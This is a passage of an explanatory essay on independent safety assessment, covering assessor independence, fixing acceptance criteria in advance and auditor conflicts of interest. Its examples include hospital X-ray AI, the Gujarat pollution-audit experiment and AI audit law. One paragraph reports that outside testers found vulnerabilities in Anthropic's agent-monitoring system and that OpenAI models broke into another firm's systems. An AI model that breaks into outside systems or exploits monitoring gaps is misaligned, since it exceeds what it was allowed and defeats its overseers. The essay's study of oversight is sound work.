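# Independent safety assessment: separating assessors from developers, fixing criteria in advance, and assuring a system across its life

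## What a safety assessor does, and why developers do not judge alone

In a safety assessment, someone who did not build a system judges whether it is safe enough to use. Engineers have assessed railways, weapons, chemical plants and nuclear power stations this way for decades. Artificial intelligence now needs the same scrutiny, although its behaviour comes largely from training on examples and even its builders cannot fully explain it.

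A safety assessor must decide whether the safety requirements suit the system's planned use and whether the system meets them, according to *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from the ISA Working Group, a panel of British engineering and computing specialists. People tend to forget the first question. For example, a lift built exactly to a specification for eight passengers is still dangerous in a building where twelve routinely crowd in.

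A safety assessment usually involves four parties. The developer is the organisation that designs, trains or builds the system. The assessor is the person or body that judges whether it is safe enough. The regulator, where a field has one, is the agency that enforces the law and established rules. The decision-maker chooses whether to use the system and answers for the consequences. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) calls the decision-maker the "accountable person".

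### A hospital and its X-ray software

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can kill, and emergency doctors often look for it on a chest X-ray. Several companies sell software that also checks these X-rays. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes one product in routine use at a hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. The software analyses each X-ray as it reaches the hospital's image archive, draws a coloured box around any suspicious area and shows a confidence score from 1 to 100.

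Suppose a vendor offers a hospital software of this kind, along with a report of the vendor's own tests. The vendor is the developer. The hospital is the decision-maker, acting through the executive who signs off on new clinical software. The assessor is a small team that neither built the software nor signs off on it, and the hospital wants its verdict before deciding. The team's independence from the vendor, and from the hospital's own radiologists, is a matter of degree, and the next section discusses how much is needed.

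The vendor's report is material for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, the safety consultant Froome (2005) divides the usual argument into four claims, which apply fairly well to the X-ray software. The first is that someone has worked out what "safe" means here and written it into the requirements. The second is that the software meets those requirements. The third is that it will stay safe over the years because the vendor and the hospital both manage it properly. The fourth is that the assumptions behind the other claims hold, for instance that a radiologist still reads every X-ray, flagged or not.

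An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition that a system must meet to pass, such as missing at most 5% of collapsed lungs. An expected result applies to a single test, and the tester writes it down before running the test. For an X-ray of a patient whose CT scan shows a collapsed left lung, the expected result is a flag on the left side.

In England, the vendor of such software must already write a safety case for the product, and every organisation that deploys it must write another for its own setting. The hospital has a right to see the vendor's report, as the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains, and needs it partly because the vendor may have left some precautions for the hospital to carry out, such as having a radiologist read every image.

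Many hospitals have no record of having done their half. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and got answers from 204. Of the deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Thousands of tools are therefore in use without a written argument that anyone could check, though the figures do not measure how many of them are dangerous. Staffing is part of the explanation. *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, BMJ Group's August 2026 account of the same team's follow-up work, reports an average of about one full-time clinical safety officer per organisation. These officers are the clinicians who oversee the risk assessments, and most fit the work around other duties.

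The rules are changing. Oskrochi and colleagues treat the two standards as legal requirements, while NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty, for now, to "have regard to" them. NHS England also concedes that the standards do not adequately cover AI.

### Auditing, assessing and advising

An auditor checks whether people followed the steps they planned. In the X-ray example, the auditor might check that the vendor had a written test plan, that two radiologists labelled each image as the plan required, and that the right person signed the results. The vendor could pass every check and still sell software that misses small collapses, because nobody thought to include them in the plan.

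A safety assessor judges whether the software is safe enough. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide to the international standards for safety-related control systems, distinguishes this from an audit, which does not judge whether safety has been achieved. An assessor reads the audit records but looks beyond them. The developer's own validation tests whether the finished product meets its requirements, and the assessor also asks whether those requirements were complete and sufficient.

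If a vendor tested its software on patients who were standing up, and a hospital's sickest patients arrive on stretchers, the software may meet a specification that is wrong for that hospital. Doctors at the University of Tokyo Hospital examined a case of this kind in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026). They ran a commercial product on X-rays of patients lying on their backs and compared its output with CT scans, using 114 sides of the chest with a collapsed lung and 340 without.

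John Walkington, a safety manager at the engineering company ABB, lists errors from real industrial assessments in Chemical Processing's *Don't Confuse a Functional Safety Audit with a Functional Safety Assessment*. Engineers had bought devices whose certification reports showed they were unsuitable for the site's conditions. Reliability calculations overrated the equipment because they used failure rates that were too low. Two teams had been changing the same safety system using different versions of its documents. Walkington thinks an audit would almost certainly have missed all of these errors. That seems too strong for the last one, since a careful auditor checks document control, but finding the first two takes someone who understands the equipment.

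Froome points out that safety is a property of the equipment, and that an orderly process is only indirect evidence of it. An assessor therefore has to be free to examine data and run separate analyses, and a developer cannot fairly withhold failure data by arguing that analysing it is not part of an audit.

Advising the developer is also a separate job from assessing. A developer whose safety case has a gap will naturally ask the assessor who found it to fill it. Froome calls this a classic problem and thinks the assessor should refuse, because an assessor who rewrites part of the argument becomes responsible for that part. The ISA Working Group recommends hiring a separate consultant for such help. An assessor can still explain why something is unacceptable. The discussion of when to assess returns to the question of where explanation becomes design help.

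At the end, the assessor recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection. In British defence, as Froome describes it, the project leader keeps full responsibility for safety and may overrule the assessor. Similarly, the hospital's executive can still sign off on software that the assessor calls unsafe, but does so against a written objection.

### Where the role came from

The British version of the job grew out of nuclear power. *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987) reports on an inquiry, held from January 1983 to March 1985, into the Central Electricity Generating Board's plan to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. The board's own Health and Safety Department dealt with the nuclear inspectorate and scrutinised safety separately from the people who ran the power stations, all the way up to board level. Froome and a colleague, Robin Bloomfield,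 drew on their experience of that arrangement as the main writers of the Ministry of Defence's Interim Defence Standard 00-56, which appeared in 1991. Defence had no statutory regulator, so they meant the new assessor to perform some of a regulator's functions as well as provide independent scrutiny.

The ministry had a practical reason to want this. Geary (1991), in *Safety Management*, an account from inside the ministry's naval engineering side, explains that experienced engineers could once judge a fairly simple mechanical system by looking at its working parts, but software hid those parts. Project teams also often left hazard analysis until a design was nearly complete, and a safety committee then spent its time gathering approvals for decisions that others had already made.

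The drafters first called the role "independent safety assessor". Late in the process the steering committee changed the last word to "auditor", and Froome blames the change for years of confusion over what the job includes. The Ministry of Defence still uses "independent safety auditor" in its 2023 edition, but defines the role as both checking that safety activities follow the plan and judging whether the results are "correct, valid and fit for purpose". Anyone hiring an assessor should look at the tasks in the contract, because the job title doesn't reliably show what the work includes.

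Other industries also adopted independent assessment. British railways made it mandatory for safety-critical work. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems across industry, requires it under the name "functional safety assessment". When Froome wrote in 2005, car makers were not required to use assessors, but some did so to protect themselves.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify a claim that a dangerous failure is extremely rare, say once in a million uses. For conventional systems, engineers also rely on an almost complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning, and would rather put simpler, better-understood safeguards around it. If they are right, the hospital's assessor faces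 a harder version of Geary's problem. Engineers could read the software of 1991 line by line, but the assessor will have to rely heavily on test results, and the available results came from the vendor.

### Three ways an assessment can mislead

None of what follows requires anyone to lie.

Developers who assess their own systems may have a stake in the result. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving. The professional engineering body IEEE told the agency that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". Developers do know their systems best, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes that they have better access to the relevant material and that, at the time, their internal methods were more mature than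 outside ones. It also records a worry that forcing companies to publish their self-assessments would make those assessments less searching.

In the X-ray case, the leniency could be innocent. A vendor's engineer might set aside forty blurred images as unfair to the software, including some on which it would have failed. The hospital isn't neutral either, since a radiologist who spent a year persuading colleagues to buy the product has a stake in it.

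A second danger arises when people settle the criteria after they have seen the results. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* reports a trial of two AI models on 2,000 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. One model found 57% of the collapsed lungs, and 66% of its alarms were correct. The other found 88%, but only 55% of its alarms were correct. Those percentages work out roughly as follows:

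| | Collapsed lungs missed, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 1,000 healthy X-rays | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 430 | 290 | 64% |
| Second model | 120 | 720 | 58% |

The first model has higher accuracy and far fewer false alarms, but the second misses far fewer patients. Someone who has already seen the table can make a reasonable case for either, and will probably find the case for the product they favour more convincing. Both models would have failed a criterion, set beforehand, of missing at most 5% of collapsed lungs.

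The last danger is that the assessor arrives too late. By the time the hospital's assessor starts work, the vendor has chosen the training images, thrown some away and decided what counts as a collapsed lung. The assessor may find no record of those choices and has little power to reverse them. Corrections also become expensive. Geary says that fixing a flaw after production typically costs 100 times as much as fixing it during specification and design. He gives no data for that figure, which he presents as common knowledge among engineers, and it concerns military equipment of the 1980s. Retraining a model may cost far less than rebuilding a ship, but the assessor faces similar pressure once the hospital has signed a contract, trained its staff and announced a start date.

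The sections that follow take these dangers in turn, beginning with the assessor's stake in the answer.

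## Choosing how independent the assessor must be

A test engineer at the vendor, a manager in the hospital's radiology department and a professor at a distant university could each assess the X-ray software. The professor seems the most independent, but may have only the vendor's images to test it on. Whoever commissions an assessment needs to know what they are separating the assessor from. They also need to decide how much separation the danger justifies, since it costs money and outsiders usually know less about the system.

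### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The usual terms for independence come from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software. Its 1998 edition, quoted in Arthur and Nance's *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (2000), distinguishes three kinds.

Technical independence means the assessors took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They are more likely to notice subtle errors that people close to the work overlook. Managerial independence means the assessors answer to an organisation outside the development and project management teams. They choose what to examine, which methods to use and when, and they report their findings without pressure from the developers. Financial independence means the developer does not control the assessors' budget, so it cannot cut short an awkward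 analysis by diverting the funding.

An assessor can have some kinds of independence without others. A vendor's in-house test team is technically independent if it wrote none of the software and uses its own methods. But if it reports to the executive in charge of the launch and is funded from that executive's budget, it has no managerial or financial independence. University researchers with a public grant have both, because the vendor can't direct them or cut their funding. If they run the vendor's test program on the vendor's images, however, they lack technical independence because they have adopted the vendor's view of the problem.

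Arthur and Nance think that in-house quality teams have too little influence when a deadline approaches. The quality staff and the developers report, at some level, to the same manager, who also has to deliver on time and within budget. According to the IEEE standard, only a separate organisation can have all three kinds of independence.

That separation is expensive. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that independent checking from the requirements stage through to deployment adds 10% to 18% to development costs, with larger projects at the lower end. They also cite a 1981 study in which finding errors earlier recovered 20% to 28% of the cost of checking that began at the coding stage, and 92% to 180% of the cost of checking that began with the requirements. These figures are old and concern conventional software. A hospital buying a finished product should also expect to save less, because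 the vendor has already made most of the mistakes that early checking would have caught cheaply.

### How standards match independence to danger

Most safety standards let a colleague check the less dangerous work and require a more independent assessor as the possible harm grows. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, has the most explicit scale. Its tables give three minimum levels of independence, from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation.

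One table in the standard bases the assessor's level of independence on the consequences of an accident. An independent person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury. If one person could die, the assessor should be an independent person or department, and if several could die, an independent department or organisation. If very many could die, it should be an independent organisation.

The other table goes by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. For a function that operates only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 allows up to about one failure in every ten times it is needed, and SIL 4 allows less than one in 10,000. The required independence rises in the same steps, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4. Where the standard allows a choice between two levels of independence,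 the higher one is called for if the design is new or complex, or if the team has little experience of similar designs.

Companies often discover too late that their assessors are not independent enough. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that an assessment acceptable at SIL 2 may not be acceptable at SIL 3, and that by the time a company notices, its assessors may already be working inside the delivery team. Intertek has an interest in giving this warning because it sells independent assessments, but companies can avoid the problem at little cost by settling the level of independence during planning.

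Car makers use ISO 26262, which has four levels of independence, I0 to I3. The vehicle-safety engineer Koopman summarises them in *Independence and Safety*. At I0 the standard recommends a check by someone other than the person who did the work, and at I1 it requires one. I2 calls for someone outside that person's team, and I3 for someone outside the department. Even at I3, the reviewer can work for the same company.

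UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, relies less on which department reviewers belong to. According to Koopman, reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They must not have taken part in the engineering, and their managers must be sufficiently independent of the design team's managers. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit the reviewers' independence.

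Europe's railways have a similar arrangement under Regulation 402/2013. A company planning a significant change to the railway must appoint an assessment body that is competent, independent of the design work, and accredited or officially recognised. The body may be in-house or external.

Britain's nuclear operators also do much of this work in-house. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects them, expects each to have people whose job is to question decisions that affect safety. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) counts a challenger as independent if that person has no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in the decision. Challengers need direct access to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that director, to the board. The amount of challenge should be proportionate to what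 is at stake for nuclear safety.

| Standard or rule | Least independence accepted | Most independence required | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Independent person | Independent organisation, which may be in-house if managed and resourced separately | Consequences of an accident, or SIL |
| ISO 26262 | Different person | Different department | Danger class of the vehicle function |
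| UL 4600 | No part in the engineering, separate managers, conflicts disclosed | The same, with outside accreditation | Whether lives depend on the system |
| EU railway rules | Accredited or recognised body, in-house or external | The same | Whether the change is significant |
| ONR guidance | No line responsibility, vested interest or earlier involvement | Permanent in-house function with access to the board | Importance to nuclear safety |

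Even for the most dangerous work, the assessor can sometimes belong to the same company. IEC 61508 lets a company use its own assessment organisation as the "independent organisation" if it is skilled in the work and has separate management and resources from the people doing the main development. The nuclear guidance also accepts in-house challengers, but ONR's own inspectors provide a further check. An AI company with no such inspectorate therefore cannot use the nuclear industry's example to justify relying on in-house challenge alone.

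### What an organisation chart leaves out

Koopman thinks levels of independence drawn from an organisation chart miss much of the problem. He defines a safety review as independent if the reviewers are technically competent to carry it out and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer, beyond their duty to use sound professional judgement.

To show why, Koopman imagines an assessor at a robotaxi company who reports to the head of engineering. The head of engineering will get a huge bonus if the assessor signs off on time, and threatens to fire the assessor and ruin their reputation in the industry if they refuse. Moving the assessor to another department would satisfy I3 but might change little, because in his story everyone up the chain is under similar pressure. The board will dismiss even the chief executive if a late launch makes the company lose its next round of funding.

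The ISO 26262 levels, he argues, depend on the company choosing a competent reviewer and on nothing influencing that reviewer indirectly. A board of experts in vehicle operations may know too little about machine learning to find the flaw in a plausible story from the engineers. Someone with a few million dollars in stock options that would become worthless after a failed launch has a stake in the answer, whatever department they work in. A close friendship with the designer can also influence a reviewer. An outside consulting firm that helped a company prepare for an assessment is no longer independent enough to carry it out.

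This criticism is persuasive, but Koopman's definition is harder to apply than the one it would replace. An organization chart shows whether two people share a manager, but it is impossible to list all of another person's incentives. The word "substantive" also leaves room for argument, since most consultants would like to be hired again. A sensible compromise is to treat the levels in the standards as a minimum and then apply Koopman's definition to each person on the team. In the hospital, a radiologist from a different department might meet the minimum but fail Koopman's definition because she had campaigned for the product.

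### Separate people can make the same mistakes

An assessor with no stake in the answer may still repeat the developer's errors. The best-known evidence comes from a software experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. At the time, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed rarely and independently of the others, a majority would almost never be wrong at the same time.

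Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used a set of radar points to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and the researchers then ran every version on one million randomly generated inputs. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs.

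The students went wrong in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they had copied from one another. The same effect can weaken an assessment. Suppose a system has 100 serious defects, and the developer and the assessor each miss 10 on average. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one defect, because 10% of 10% is 1%. But suppose 80 of the defects are easy and both parties always find them, while 20 are hard and each party independently misses half. Each still misses 10 on average, but both now miss about five, a quarter of the hard ones. The second check is still worth having, but it lets through about five times as many defects as it would if the misses were unrelated.

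The experiment is limited as evidence about assessors because the participants were students who solved a single problem, and they wrote programs rather than examining someone else's. It therefore does not justify applying the tenfold excess to safety assessment. The mechanism is more general, because it requires only that people with similar training find the same things difficult.

An assessor who reuses the developer's test data has a worse problem, having taken over the developer's choices as well. Imagine a test set containing 1,000 X-rays of patients who really had a collapsed lung. The vendor's radiologists labelled the set by looking at the X-rays alone, and they recognised 900 of the collapses and labelled the other 100 images healthy. The software flags 870 of the 900, and 20 of the 100 that the radiologists missed:

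| Reference used | Collapsed lungs counted | Missed by the software | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's labels | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| CT scans | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

With the vendor's labels, the software comfortably meets a criterion of missing at most 5%, and an assessor who reruns the test will get the same figure. Under those labels, the 20 extra collapses that the software found would count as false alarms. An assessor would need CT scans, as the University of Tokyo doctors had, to see that the software fails the criterion.

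Rerunning the vendor's test is still useful for checking that the vendor calculated the results correctly and reported them honestly. To learn whether the software works, the assessor should collect new cases, ideally from the hospital's own patients, and establish the right answers by a different method from the vendor's.

### When distance costs competence

Some engineers think their profession overrates independence. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, hosted a seminar on that question, and its *ISA WG Webinar 1* (2020) records the answers to audience questions. One participant, who had worked on a system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were somewhere in the supply chain, and asked how to use their knowledge without also taking on their conflicts of interest. The answer was that contracts with suppliers can include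 protections for independence, but that this involves trade-offs. Another answer was that nobody regulates independent safety assessors in the UK, so customers often have to judge an assessor's competence without help.

The same shortage affects assessments of the most advanced AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors who are free from commercial and political influence and expert in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Few organisations could cover all of that, so the paper suggests subcontracting and consortia, and lists the need for more audit providers among the most urgent challenges. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. That seems right for independence, but it temporarily worsens the shortage by keeping out engineers who have just left a developer and know the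 most about how its systems work.

Early experience suggests that a few skilled outsiders can find a lot but quickly run out of capacity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

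The case for using an assessor close to the developer is strongest when the alternative is an outsider who cannot follow the technical argument. Such an outsider has to accept the developer's explanations and so is not technically independent in any useful sense. Koopman's definition sensibly makes competence part of independence. This doesn't mean the developer's experts should judge the system. They can explain it to the assessor, whose team needs someone who can tell a good explanation from a bad one. ONR similarly separates advice from challenge, allowing advisers but not challengers to have a vested interest in the activity.

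### What the law requires for AI

For some systems, the law partly determines how independent the assessor must be. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements. For some of these systems, a notified body carries out the assessment. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has designated to check products against EU law.

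The original act, adopted by the European Union (2024), lets developers assess themselves for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. But developers of systems for remote identification of people and other listed biometric uses need a notified body unless they have fully applied the official technical standards. Outside areas such as policing and immigration, they may choose which notified body to use.

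These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

The X-ray software falls under the later date. European law on medical devices already requires a notified body to check most software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same procedure will also cover the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies for medical devices may do this extra work under their existing status if the authorities have already checked that they have the necessary expertise, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, the association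 of these bodies, complains that governments did little for almost two years to set up the designation procedures. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, so the arrangement may change again.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, test their models for the most serious risks. Signing is voluntary, and the code excuses a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The 2026 amendments describe the codes as having "limited legal effect", meaning that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the act.

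Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* notes that the law applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

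The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version lawmakers sent forward before the signing, requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in the safety of such models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These conditions come close to Koopman's definition. However, the auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following the safety framework it wrote for itself. That is mostly an audit in the sense explained earlier, and a company could pass it with a framework that is too weak.

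### A level for the X-ray software

A notified body's certificate would give the hospital some independent evidence about the product. The hospital still needs its own assessor, because the certificate would not establish whether the software is safe enough to use with its patients and machines and on its night shifts.

IEC 61508 covers control systems, not diagnostic software, but its scale is a reasonable starting point. A missed collapse could kill one patient, which suggests an independent person or department, and the software's novelty favours a department. The risk of repeated harm may call for more independence, since a software flaw can harm one patient after another of the same type until somebody notices. However, a radiologist still reads every X-ray and will catch many of the software's misses, which reduces that risk.

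The hospital should therefore require complete separation from the vendor. Nobody on the assessment team should work for the vendor, hold its shares or have advised it, and the vendor should have no control over the team's methods, schedule or budget. Within the hospital, a separate department is enough. The team could report to the medical director, provided that a different executive signs off on the software, and be funded from the patient safety budget rather than the radiology or digital budgets. The clinical safety officer could lead it, with a statistician and a radiologist from another hospital. The visiting radiologist would supply expertise that the safety officer lacks and would not have to keep working with the colleagues who wanted the product. The team should test the software on the hospital's own X-rays, including those of patients on stretchers, and use CT scans as the reference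 where available.

Assessors from a separate organisation would be even safer, but they would cost more and know less about how the emergency department works at night. Because clinical safety officers are scarce, several hospitals might do better to share a team than to each hire a firm.

Two changes would justify choosing an assessor from outside the hospital. If the hospital's leaders had already staked their reputations on the product, no department would be far enough from the pressure, as in Koopman's robotaxi company. If the hospital planned to let the software clear X-rays that no radiologist would then read, nobody would catch anything it missed, so the assessor should come from a separate organisation.

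## Appointing and paying the assessor

The hospital in the example chooses and pays its own assessor, as organisations do in most industries. Public companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and many factories pay the inspectors who check their working conditions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. Their experiment with pollution auditors in India gives the most direct evidence on what changes when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor.

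### How the client's choice bends the findings

Suppose the X-ray vendor wants an outside endorsement before it approaches any hospitals, and the evidence for its software is borderline. Of five competent firms, two would pass the software and three would fail it. The vendor asks all five how they would treat blurred images, then hires one of the two that would pass it. Even if that firm reports exactly what it believes, its report misleads hospitals, because they never learn that three other firms would have failed the software.

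Repeat business adds pressure to be lenient once the work has begun. If the firm charges £40,000 and the vendor needs two assessments a year, five years of work is worth £400,000. A failing verdict on the first assessment earns the same £40,000 as a pass but puts the other £360,000 at risk. Other vendors also hear which firms are accommodating, so leniency can bring in new clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business to lose.

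The same economists also found signs that auditors known for accurate work could charge more, even in India's pollution audits. But the results below show that this premium was far too small to keep most auditors honest.

Familiarity with a developer's staff can make an assessor less critical, even one who isn't thinking about the next contract. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, asked Maurice Chiodo about this idea. Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects such evaluators to get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who runs a consultancy, called the arrangement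 "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo and Edwards are speaking from experience, but there is also statistical evidence. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods paid. They also reported fewer at factories they had personally visited before. Auditors and payers were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, both results are what we would expect from the conflict of interest.

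Conflicts of interest that arise from future job prospects are harder to see. An engineer at a small testing organisation may hope to work for one of the AI companies it assesses, where the pay is usually much better. This conflict won't appear in the organisation's contract or accounts, because it lies in one employee's plans.

Assessors may not notice any of these influences. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave people information about a company and asked them to estimate its value while playing a role, such as the buyer's or seller's auditor. The estimates leaned towards the client's interest. The researchers then asked for private estimates and offered money for accuracy, which gave participants a reason to correct any deliberate bias. The estimates still favoured the client, so participants seem to have believed them.

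The participants had no professional licence or reputation to protect, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the bias is among working assessors. But it does suggest that punishing assessors who lie will not be enough to prevent biased assessments, because a biased assessor may sincerely think the software is safe.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water readings, and reported to the state's pollution control board.

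Under the scheme's safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Audit prices were also too low for many auditors to have been taking all the readings. Plants in the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, or about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors reportedly sold a report for as little as 10,000.

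The board let the researchers try something different in the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Of 473 plants, 240 stayed in the old system and 233, chosen at random, entered a new one for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
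- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, so plants appeared compliant without the readings being suspiciously low.

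| | Old system: plant hires and pays | New system: random assignment, central pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but some remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the last column shows. During the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the drop in false reports cannot be due to better auditors moving into the new system.

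About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. (J-PAL is the four economists' research network.) Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate is also affected by a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

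The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections as an alternative. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to one of its funders, found that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. That result was preliminary, and the estimated effect was about half that of the audit reform, so it does not rule out a benefit from extra inspections.

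The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every plant in the new system got all four and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the others. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one, after falling through the first year. This is consistent with the bonus making auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

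The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could keep inventing readings if nobody back-checked them, and plants would still look for lenient auditors if back-checks were the only change. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring anything. An organisation that copies only the cheapest part of the package is therefore unlikely to achieve an 80% reduction.

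Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Plants still pay, but at a fixed price, and software picks the auditor without input from regulators or auditors. India's national rules of 2025 also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published in Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

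### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Sometimes the developer's own employees do part of the official assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' staff carry out certification work on its behalf, partly because it has too few people to check every design itself. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them.

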